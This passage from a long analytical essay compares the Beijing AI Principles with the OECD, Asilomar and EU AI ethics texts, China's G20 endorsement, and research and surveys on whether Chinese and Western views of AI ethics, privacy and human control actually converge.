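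The OECD's drafting group had more than 50 experts, including people from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society. The known endorsers of the Beijing text include no trade union or consumer group. This may help explain why the OECD text mentions labour rights and "social dialogue" (talks between employers, workers and governments), while the Beijing clause on employment mentions neither.

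The OECD's experts held four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and an OECD committee approved a draft in mid-March, ten weeks before BAAI released the Beijing text. The Beijing text is therefore very unlikely to have shaped the OECD's. The OECD's text could have influenced the Beijing one if Zeng or his colleagues saw a draft.

### The two texts clause by clause

In the table, "present" means a text covers the subject, even briefly, and "partial" means it covers only one side of the subject. The marks do not measure how strict a clause is.

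| Subject | Beijing AI Principles | OECD AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Present: society, humanity and ecology | Present: people and the planet |
| Human rights | Present: privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights | Present: a longer list, with labour rights |
| Fairness | Present: fair design, less discrimination, inclusion | Present: equality, non-discrimination, social justice |
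| Transparency | Present: explainable systems and informed consent | Present: disclosure, explanation and information for a challenge |
| Safety | Present: robust, reliable and controllable systems | Present: robust systems that people can override |
| Accountability | Partial: accountable systems, but no rule on who answers for them | Present: AI actors answer according to their roles |
| Environment | Present | Present |
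| Employment | Present: caution, retraining and new forms of work | Present: retraining, social protection and social dialogue |
| Openness and monopoly | Present: open platforms to prevent monopolies | Partial: open data, open-source tools and competition |
| International cooperation | Present | Present |
| Racing | Present: avoid a "malicious AI race" | Absent |
| AGI and superintelligence | Present: research on risks and strategic designs | Absent by name |
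| Revision of the rules | Present: revise principles, policies and regulations | Present: review national rules and report on the text itself |
| Democratic values and the rule of law | Absent | Present |
| Harmony or symbiosis | Present: cooperation and "Optimizing Symbiosis" | Absent |

Both texts cover nine of the fifteen subjects, and a reader who saw only those nine rows would have trouble guessing which text came from China.

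The marks for accountability are debatable. Under "Be Responsible", researchers and developers should reduce the risks of their products, which is a large part of accountability. However, if a hospital's diagnostic system misses cancers, the Beijing text does not specify whether the hospital or the developer is accountable for them. The OECD text at least makes each accountable for its own role, though a court would still have to decide what that role was.

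### Rights in both texts

Both the Beijing and OECD texts seek to protect individuals and society. The Beijing principle "For Humanity" calls for respect for human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights, and also refers to the "overall interests of mankind". The OECD text mentions the societal aims of social justice, inclusive growth and reducing inequality.

The texts differ more in what they offer a person whom AI treats badly. Suppose a bank uses AI to refuse a loan. Under the Beijing text, the applicant should have given informed consent about the system's impact on her interests. Under the OECD text, she should know that AI was involved and receive information that lets her challenge the refusal. She would want both, because consent gives her a chance to go to another bank before the decision but does not help her correct a mistake afterwards. A challenge can correct the mistake,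 but only if someone at the bank has the power to change the result.

A similar difference appears in employment. If a bank plans to replace 2,000 clerks, the OECD text supports retraining, income support and talks with their union, but it gives governments little reason to question the replacement itself. The Beijing text calls for caution before anyone promotes an application with huge effects on jobs, so a critic could use it to argue for a slower start. Once the bank had decided to go ahead, the OECD clause would give the clerks more practical help.

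### Democratic values and the rule of law

The OECD text does not define "democratic values". The sentence after the phrase lists freedom, dignity, equality, privacy, fairness and labour rights, among other things, but does not mention elections. Most of the list overlaps with the Beijing text. Egypt and Saudi Arabia have both adhered to the OECD principles, so governments that are not liberal democracies can evidently accept the phrase.

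The rule of law is a more definite idea, because it usually means that officials are subject to the law. Suppose a city uses AI to delete posts that accuse the mayor of corruption. A critic could quote the Beijing text's call to respect freedom and rights. She could also use the OECD text to ask what law allowed this, cite the clause on freedom of expression, and demand the information needed to contest the deletions.

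The mayor could answer that the posts were false and that, under the OECD text, AI actors should address misinformation. The same clause also protects freedom of expression, so he would need to show that he had respected it, but the OECD has no court that could make him do so. The reference to the rule of law gives the critic a better argument, but whether it gets her posts back depends on her country's courts.

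### Nature, platforms and racing

The Beijing text mentions nature more often, beginning with its preamble, which calls for AI that benefits "mankind and nature". But the OECD text has also mentioned the planet and the protection of natural environments from the start. If a data centre would dry up a river, people living nearby could cite either text to object. The difference is mostly one of emphasis, and the OECD's 2024 revision reduced it.

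The Beijing text addresses platform monopolies more directly than the OECD text does. If one company held 80% of a country's medical images, "Open and Share" would support an open platform as a way to weaken that company's monopoly. The OECD text encourages open datasets and data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of others, and says governments should encourage competition. These measures could lead to much the same result, but the OECD text justifies sharing mainly by its benefits for innovation and fairness, so it gives less support to someone who thinks the company has become too powerful.

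The texts differ more over racing. The Beijing text calls for avoiding a malicious race, while the OECD's preamble expresses the hope that trustworthiness will become "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", meaning that companies would compete to be trusted. This can work when customers can tell which product is safer, as they can with cars that have published crash-test results. It works badly when they can't, because a laboratory may lose customers by testing more carefully than its rivals.

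The OECD's call for common technical standards could help limit rushed development, since a standard could set a minimum testing period for everybody. But only the Beijing text explicitly warns against rushing, and it does so in a single phrase of uncertain meaning.

### Superintelligence and symbiosis

The OECD text does not mention AGI or superintelligence, even after its 2024 revision, which the OECD presented as a response to general-purpose and generative AI. However, the text's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a superintelligence, so all five principles would apply to one.

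For a dangerous system already running, the OECD's clause on overriding and retiring it is more useful than the Beijing text's call for research and strategic designs. However, the OECD clause works only if people can still switch the system off. The Beijing text encourages research into what happens if they cannot. A government preparing for very advanced AI would do well to adopt both clauses.

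The Beijing and OECD texts differ less on symbiosis than they may appear to. The OECD's preamble calls for a "human-centric approach", and the Beijing text states under "For Humanity" that AI should serve humanity. The Beijing principle "Optimizing Symbiosis" is about cooperation among people, which the OECD text also calls for. Neither text gives humans any duties towards AI. Those duties come from Zeng's principles of 2018 and 2023, so a contrast between a human-centred OECD and a China that treats machines as partners compares the OECD with a few researchers' proposals.

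### Asilomar and the European guidelines

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a Western set, covered racing and superintelligence two years before the Beijing text. One principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". This is clearer than the Beijing clause because it covers laboratories that rush without ill will. Another is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided.

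The Asilomar text is also stricter about very advanced AI. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that can improve or copy themselves in a way that could quickly get out of hand. It also states that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity, rather than one state or organisation. The Beijing text sets no such condition on building superintelligence. Zeng had studied earlier principle sets closely and probably knew the Asilomar text, but the resemblance is too general to show that he borrowed from it.

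| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | Beijing, 2019 | OECD, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Present | Present | Absent |
| Superintelligence by name | Present | Present | Absent |
| Democratic values or the rule of law by name | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Environment | Absent | Present | Present |
| Monopolies over data or platforms | Absent | Present | Partial |

The absence of democratic values from the Beijing text is weaker evidence of a Chinese outlook than it first appears, because the Asilomar text, which came out of a conference in California, does not name them either. However, the Asilomar text does say that control of advanced AI should respect and improve the "social and civic processes" on which a healthy society depends. This comes close to a defence of democracy, and the Beijing text has nothing similar.

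An organisation's position can also change after it publishes a set of principles. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the Asilomar principles, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement's page shows more than 106,000 signatures. The proposed prohibition goes far beyond anything in the Asilomar, Beijing or OECD texts.

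The European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, nearly seven weeks before the Beijing text. One of the seven requirements is societal and environmental well-being, and under the guidelines developers should consider other sentient beings as well as people. Chinese authors were therefore not alone in 2019 in showing concern for non-human life. The guidelines also include a list of questions that a company can use to assess its own systems, which neither the Beijing nor the OECD principles contain.

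### The G20 and China's acceptance of the OECD wording

On 9 June 2019, fifteen days after the Beijing text was released, China's government, as a member of the G20, accepted much of the OECD's wording. The G20's trade and digital economy ministers had met in Tsukuba, Japan, with all members present, according to their ministerial statement (G20, 2019).

In the annex to their statement, the G20 ministers wrote that the G20 "supports" the OECD's five principles on trustworthy AI and only "takes note of" its five recommendations to governments. The G20 is often said to have "endorsed" the OECD principles, which is stronger than the ministers' wording. The ministers also committed themselves to a human-centred approach guided by these principles, which they described as non-binding. The G20's leaders met in Osaka later that month, and the OECD writes in one document that they "welcomed" the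 G20 principles and in another that they "endorsed" them.

G20 ministers supported both the principles and the recommendations in a later statement, reproduced in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. Each government promised to advance them "in accordance with national priorities". This endorsement was stronger but left a large loophole, because a government can always say that something else is a higher priority.

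The G20 ministers kept the sentence that asks AI actors to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". China therefore endorsed, at ministerial level, words that are missing from the Beijing text. Eight days later its national expert committee issued the National Governance Principles, and none of their eight headings mentions democracy or the rule of law. The Chinese government was apparently willing to accept the phrase in a joint statement with other countries, while the experts writing for a Chinese audience chose different words.

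Diplomats often accept wording they would not have chosen in order to get a joint statement, so China's acceptance is weak evidence that its officials share the OECD's understanding of democracy. It is much better evidence against the claim that China rejects the OECD principles as Western. Chinese citizens and companies can fairly point out that their government has supported all five.

The OECD principles do not represent only Western countries, since Japan and South Korea are OECD members and Singapore has adhered to the principles. India and Senegal, which are not OECD members, belong to a partnership with the OECD that works on putting the principles into practice. The partnership had 46 members by February 2026, according to the OECD. The absence of superintelligence and racing from the OECD principles does not reflect a general Western view either, since American researchers had written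 about both at Asilomar.

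## Whether Chinese and Western principles mean the same things

Chinese and Western AI principles use many of the same words, but researchers disagree about how much agreement this shows. Some have compared the topics the texts share and see a common ethics emerging. Others think "privacy" or "fairness" requires different conduct in China and in Europe. Both views are reasonable, because two governments can share a concern and still disagree about what it requires people to do.

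### The 2018 study of shared topics

Linking AI Principles, the platform that Zeng's group built to compare principle sets, began with a study of 27 of them. Thirteen came from universities, non-profits and similar bodies, four from governments and ten from industry. Zeng and colleagues mostly used the titles of the individual principles, with some explanatory text where a title was unclear. They then worked in four steps:

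1. They chose ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI or superintelligence.
2. They listed keywords for each topic by hand. For fairness, these were "fairness", "justice", "bias", "discrimination" and "prejudice".
3. They used word vectors to find more words with similar meanings.
4. They marked a topic as covered if any of its words appeared in a principle set even once.

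A word vector is a list of numbers that a program gives to a word, based on the words that usually appear near it. Words that turn up in similar sentences get similar lists. Zeng and colleagues used vectors that Google had made from news articles, and measured the similarity of two vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. If "fairness" were (3, 4) and "fair" were (4, 3), their similarity would be (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. An unrelated word at (4, −3) would score 0 with "fairness". For each keyword, the researchers ranked other words by this score and read down the list until they reached one with an obviously different meaning. They dropped that word and everything below it, so the cut-off depended on their judgement.

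With the longer word lists, the researchers found many more topics in the 27 sets. Zeng's own Harmonious AI Principles covered eight of the ten topics, which put them joint seventh, but they ranked only 16th by keywords because they lacked detail. The software company SAP ranked higher by keywords (tenth) than by topics (joint 14th), because its principles covered collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety at length but apparently left out sharing, accountability and AGI.

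The principles also differed by type of organisation. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, and governments mentioned accountability significantly less often than academic bodies did. A Chinese company's principles might therefore be closer to an American company's than to a Chinese ministry's.

Zeng and colleagues concluded that nobody should simply adopt one of the sets, and that researchers should study how the sets "interact and complement each other". According to Zeng's 2020 slides, the number of sets worldwide had grown to at least 76 by the end of October that year, and none covered more than 70% of a more detailed list of topics. He still thought the sets should complete one another instead of competing.

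This is sensible advice for anyone drafting new principles, but the 2018 study is weak evidence that China and the West agree. Of the 27 sets, only Zeng's own came from mainland China, while four came from Japan. Two sets can also fill each other's gaps and still conflict. If one calls for publishing all AI models and the other for keeping dangerous models secret, a combined text would cover more topics, but a laboratory with a dangerous model could not follow both principles.

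### What a word count misses

A more basic limit is that the method can give two documents the same score on a topic when they take different positions on it. One hospital might promise to respect patients' privacy by sharing records only with their consent, and another might state that privacy must never delay a police request. Both would score as covering privacy, though a patient would have good reason to prefer the first.

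Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that ambiguous words caused problems. "Race" means a competition in the Asilomar principles and a human characteristic in a trade union federation's list. "Self-improvement" can mean an AI improving itself, which is treated as a danger, or the duty to improve that the Japanese society for AI places on researchers. "Transparency" can help a defendant challenge a court's decision or help an engineer find out why a machine failed, and only some texts distinguish these purposes. A better list of keywords could separate the two meanings of "race", but someone would still have to read the principles to find out what they require.

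*From What to How*, the review of AI ethics tools, includes a comparison by meaning. It sorts five texts, among them the OECD, EU and Beijing principles, under five themes. For the OECD and Beijing texts, the result is:

| Theme | OECD AI Principles | Beijing AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Doing good | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | "Do Good" |
| Avoiding harm | Robustness, security and safety | "Be Responsible", "Control Risks" |
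| Autonomy | Human-centred values and fairness | "For Humanity" |
| Justice | Human-centred values and fairness | "Be Diverse and Inclusive", "Be Ethical" |
| Explaining and answering for AI | Transparency and explainability; accountability | "Be Ethical" |

The match is real, but the choice of rows makes it look closer than it is. The comparison uses six of the Beijing text's seven principles for research and development. It leaves out "Open and Share" and all eight principles on use and governance, including those on employment, a malicious AI race and superintelligence. The five themes come from an earlier European framework that Luciano Floridi, one of the reviewers, helped write. The table therefore shows that the Beijing text contains themes familiar in Europe, but not whether European texts contain the Beijing themes.

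*From What to How* also calls the consensus "fragile". The texts use slightly different terms, so it is hard to guarantee that they mean the same thing, and a country or company can switch to another set of principles whenever convenient.

Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, is much more confident. He uses the later collection on Linking AI Principles, with more than 100 sets of principles, and finds "deep ethical convergence despite cultural diversity", meaning that the same ten or so concerns, such as fairness, safety, dignity and sustainability, recur in texts from different cultures. He thinks cultures are producing a shared ethics by responding to one another.

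Younas bases his argument on what he calls an "interpretive reading" of the platform's keywords, and he does not count how many Chinese or Western sets support each concern. The keywords are also a poor test, because the platform's builders chose them to capture what principle sets have in common. Younas points out that many sets echo earlier ones, which fits his theory of dialogue between cultures but also means that 100 sets are not 100 independent opinions. For example, a drafter may copy "accountability" from an OECD document because people expect a respectable list to include it.

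Younas allows that the shared words can differ in meaning. In his account, fairness can come from equal rights in Western thought, from social harmony in Confucian thought or from divine justice in Islamic law. It is enough for him that all three traditions recognise fairness as a question worth discussing together. The evidence for this modest kind of convergence is good.

### The case that the principles differ

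Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compared China's eight National Governance Principles with the seven requirements of the EU's expert group. They found that both promote fairness, robustness, privacy, safety and transparency. But they argue that the Chinese principles direct developers towards a better society, while the European requirements protect individuals from particular harms.

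Fairness is their clearest example. The EU guidelines name groups who may suffer discrimination, for instance because of gender, ethnicity or disability. The Chinese principles also refer to upgrading all industries, reducing regional disparities and preventing data monopolies. Suppose a bank's software approves equal shares of men and women but rejects nearly everyone from a poor province. A critic would find more support in the Chinese principles, because they explicitly mention regional inequality. If the software rejected disabled applicants everywhere, she would find more support in the European list. Both texts are broad enough to cover both cases, but an inspector would check different things first depending on which text she used.

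Fung and Etienne also consider the European principle stricter, because it says AI "must be fair", while the Chinese one says AI should eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". But some English translations of the Chinese principle lack that phrase, and the European "must" was not law either.

Fung and Etienne trace the differences to Confucian ideas of virtuous government in China and to the Enlightenment and the experience of totalitarianism in Europe. They argue that Europeans learned to fear the state, while Chinese citizens trust it to protect them. Their own account of Japan weakens this explanation, because Japan has a similar Confucian and Buddhist heritage, yet the Japanese trust their government less than people in many EU countries do. Fung and Etienne also attribute Chinese trust to decades of economic growth, which explains the difference from Japan better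 than Confucian heritage does.

Fung and Etienne are less convincing when they describe the Chinese approach as concerned with what AI does now rather than what it might become. The national principles end with research on more advanced AI, and the Beijing text mentions superintelligence. Despite the contrasts they draw, Fung and Etienne conclude that the Chinese and European guidelines are complementary and that countries should adopt them together. Zeng, who started from what the texts share, recommended much the same.

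### Privacy in China and the EU

"Privacy" is a useful word for comparing the two systems because it appears in every text considered here. For example, a fitness app that records where its users run might have customers in a Chinese city and a European one.

First, the company sells the routes to an insurer without asking anyone. This breaches the privacy principle in both places, and Chinese regulators act against such companies. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 that November for failing to meet privacy standards. The paper uses these cases to correct the Western belief that China cares little about privacy.

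Next, the police ask the company for the names of everyone who ran past a certain square on the evening of a protest. According to Fung and Etienne, the European and Chinese meanings of privacy differ here. European privacy protects people from the state as well as from companies, so the police need a justification that a court can examine. Chinese privacy, they write, protects people from companies and criminals, but the state "retains full access". The banned apps fit their account, since those cases show the state protecting users from companies but don't show who protects users from the state.

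The national principles would not help the runners much. Fung and Etienne point out that these principles warn sternly against the illegal use of personal data. But police use of the data is legal if the law lets them have it.

"Full access" is too simple, and Fung and Etienne cite no statute for it. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, after they wrote, limits state bodies to the data they need for their legal duties. European police can also get location data when they have legal authority. In practice, the runners' privacy depends on whether a judge or regulator independent of the police can refuse the request. Neither set of principles provides for such a judge or regulator, so the difference between China and Europe lies mainly in their institutions.

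A principle that restricts the state does not guarantee that the state will hold back, either. Fung and Etienne cite a Carnegie Endowment study that found AI surveillance systems in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Democracies may use these systems under tighter rules, or may have them more often simply because they are richer.

Fung and Etienne also write that Chinese citizens readily accept the state's access, much as children accept that their parents look after them. The survey evidence supports a weaker claim. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares the views of 60 people in China and 52 in Germany on what AI might do within ten years. Negative scores indicate dislike. AI that supervises people's private lives scored −25.0% in China and −63.6% in Germany, while AI that supervises public behaviour scored 2.6% and −27.8%. The Chinese participants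 minded less, but they still disliked supervision of private life and saw even less benefit in it than the Germans did. With so few participants, a few different answers could change these averages considerably. The survey items also did not specify whether a government or a company would do the supervising.

A larger survey, summarised on Zeng's 2020 slides, supports the same conclusion. It asked 1,137 people about private information during the Covid-19 pandemic. They felt that privacy still mattered even then, though they were more willing to allow access to their facial data when security was a serious concern.

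A Chinese dispute over cameras in schools shows that people there also object when a public institution monitors them. In an essay published in shorter form in the newspaper Guangming Daily in January 2021, Zeng recounts that some schools and universities installed software that read students' facial expressions in class. Members of the public and several education departments objected, and the schools suspended it. Zeng adds that schools in the United States and Europe made the same mistake within months. Parents in all three places would probably have understood one another's complaint, though the Chinese parents were helped by having officials on their side.

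### Cooperating without agreeing on everything

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Zeng and their co-authors accept that deep disagreements exist, for instance about how individuals, society and the state should relate to one another. But they think misunderstanding damages trust more than people usually suppose, and that countries can agree on rules without agreeing on the reasons for them.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues give China's social credit system as an example of misunderstanding. Western reports often said that it gave each of 1.4 billion citizens a single score. The researchers cite work that found a web of separate schemes, many of them aimed at fraud or at corruption in local government, with financial institutions giving most of the scores. They still expect real grounds for concern, but argue that critics should object to the system that exists. Chinese scholars at a workshop they held in July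 2019 said that people in China also misunderstand the West, tending to treat it as if it were all America and so overlooking how much American and European privacy rules differ.

They draw on two accounts of agreement without shared reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people who disagree about fundamentals agree on how to settle a particular case. The philosopher John Rawls wrote of an "overlapping consensus", in which groups support the same norm for different reasons. Their main example is human rights. Buddhists and Western liberals have very different views of the self, but both can reject torture.

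This approach would suit the classroom cameras. Zeng objects to them partly because they harm the relationship between teachers and students, while a European lawyer might object that each pupil has a right to privacy. Both could agree to the same ban without discussing the philosophy behind their objections.

Zeng and the lawyer agreed about one kind of software, but their reasons could lead them to disagree about a slightly different kind. Zeng praises Japanese schools for using AI to prevent bullying, which he considers a good way to protect pupils. The lawyer might see another camera pointed at children and object again.

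Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, made a general version of this objection in 2009, arguing that norms with different justifications may become too "thin" to require anything. Johnny Søraker acknowledged that such agreements may be fragile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is more robust if several traditions support it, because it does not depend on any one of them. This is true when each tradition supports the whole norm, but if each supports a different part, the signatories will discover this the first time someone applies the norm to a hard case.

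Countries with different philosophies did agree on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, one of their examples, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined. The states that mattered most lacked an interest in joining, and a better understanding of one another's ethics might not have changed that.

Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty. By 2018, 28 countries supported a ban. China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but not on developing or producing them. Saying that China favoured "a ban" would therefore be true, but would mislead anyone who assumed it covered development and production. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues consider international agreement especially important for military AI. For health care, by contrast, they expect regional standards to be acceptable and perhaps necessary, because cultures weigh the benefits and risks differently.

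They also recommend translating key documents, exchanging researchers and running joint projects. Some of this has happened. CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) reports that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Zeng were still chairing a yearly workshop that grew out of the paper. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, collects Chinese statements in favour of cooperation. One is a call from CnAISDA, China's AI safety institute, for countries around the world to take part in governing AI. Zeng is one of the institute's leaders. MIRI has an interest in finding such statements, and it is much easier to call for cooperation than to agree on a rule about when to stop training a model.

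### Tool, partner or competitor

In his essay, Zeng argues that cultures also differ in how they see AI. He writes that the West mainly regards it as a tool, Japan regards it as a companion and "quasi-member" of society, and most science fiction presents it as an enemy. He expects these views to produce different kinds of risk. If he is right, "human control" might sound disrespectful to someone who sees AI as a companion, even if it seems like common sense to someone who sees it as a tool.

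The best experimental evidence on this question comes from Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. They surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. Each participant read about one imaginary future system, such as an AI that manages a home, helps a team at work or monitors endangered animals. Participants then rated how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it. They also chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI, for example one with feelings and one without.

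| Question | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling AI, from 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connecting with AI, from 1 to 5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Would like AI to have feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Would like AI to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Would like AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Would like AI to set the terms of interaction | 20% | 20% | 52% |

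These large differences fit Zeng's idea of a partner surprisingly well. Ge and colleagues explain them with two models of the self. In the independent model, common among European Americans, a person acts on a passive environment. In the interdependent model, common in China, people and their surroundings shape each other. In an earlier survey by the same team, Chinese participants were more likely to want the environment to influence the person, which supports this explanation.

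But the Chinese participants also wanted to keep control, with an average score of 3.72, well above the middle of the scale. Group membership accounted for about 17% of the variation in answers about connection but only 5% in answers about control. A Chinese policy that combines harmony with human control, as the 2021 Ethical Norms do, would suit these participants well.

The results also undermine the idea of a single Western view. African Americans were close to European Americans on control but fell between the other two groups on connection and on most of the preferred features. Averaging all Americans together would have hidden these differences.

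Ge and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The Chinese participants had an average age of about 32, compared with 40 for the European Americans, and 70% of them were men. The differences remained when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. Still, people who say they would like a home assistant with feelings may change their minds when it shows negative ones, and none of the six scenarios involved a superintelligence.

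Other surveys show that seeing AI as a tool is not especially Western. In *Public Perception of AI* (2024), a survey of several countries, 89% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI is a tool for problem solving, the highest figure of any country. The average was 68%, and in France it was 51%. Zeng and Sun themselves write in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023) that people accept AI as "a tool to serve humanity". A person can see AI as a tool and also want a friendly relationship with it, so the two surveys are compatible, but they conflict with Zeng's neat division between cultures.

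The fear of AI as an enemy, familiar from Western films, also appears in China. Fung and Etienne claim that people in China have had little inclination to worry about existential risk, and Younas suggests that many non-Western traditions do not treat powerful newcomers as a catastrophe. But in 2021, Zeng and Sun asked 1,032 people in China about "strong AI", meaning AGI and superintelligence. About 69% thought it could coexist harmoniously with humans, and 68% thought it would pose an existential risk. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% must have believed both.

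The sample was not representative, because the researchers spread the survey partly through the messaging service WeChat and about 29% of the participants worked in AI research or development. The survey shows that fear of superintelligence is common among educated Chinese people interested in the subject, but it can't be used to estimate how common that fear is in the whole country.

People can fear AI without wanting it to slow down. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that 27.4% of respondents in a Chinese survey by Zeng's Center for Long-term AI supported a pause in training giant AI systems. In a 2023 American YouGov poll that asked a similar question, 58–61% supported a pause. The gap is wide, but wording matters. Another American survey found 51% support when it said that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed a letter calling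 for a pause.

The newest poll is a reason to read such numbers cautiously, because it seems to conflict with an earlier one. According to South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026), a University College London survey found attitudes in China "strikingly positive", with only a small minority expecting AI to lead to fewer job openings. Two years earlier, *Public Perception of AI* had placed China among the countries most worried about AI replacing people's jobs. Opinion may have changed quickly, the surveys may have reached different people, or some people may fear for their own jobs while expecting plenty of openings elsewhere.
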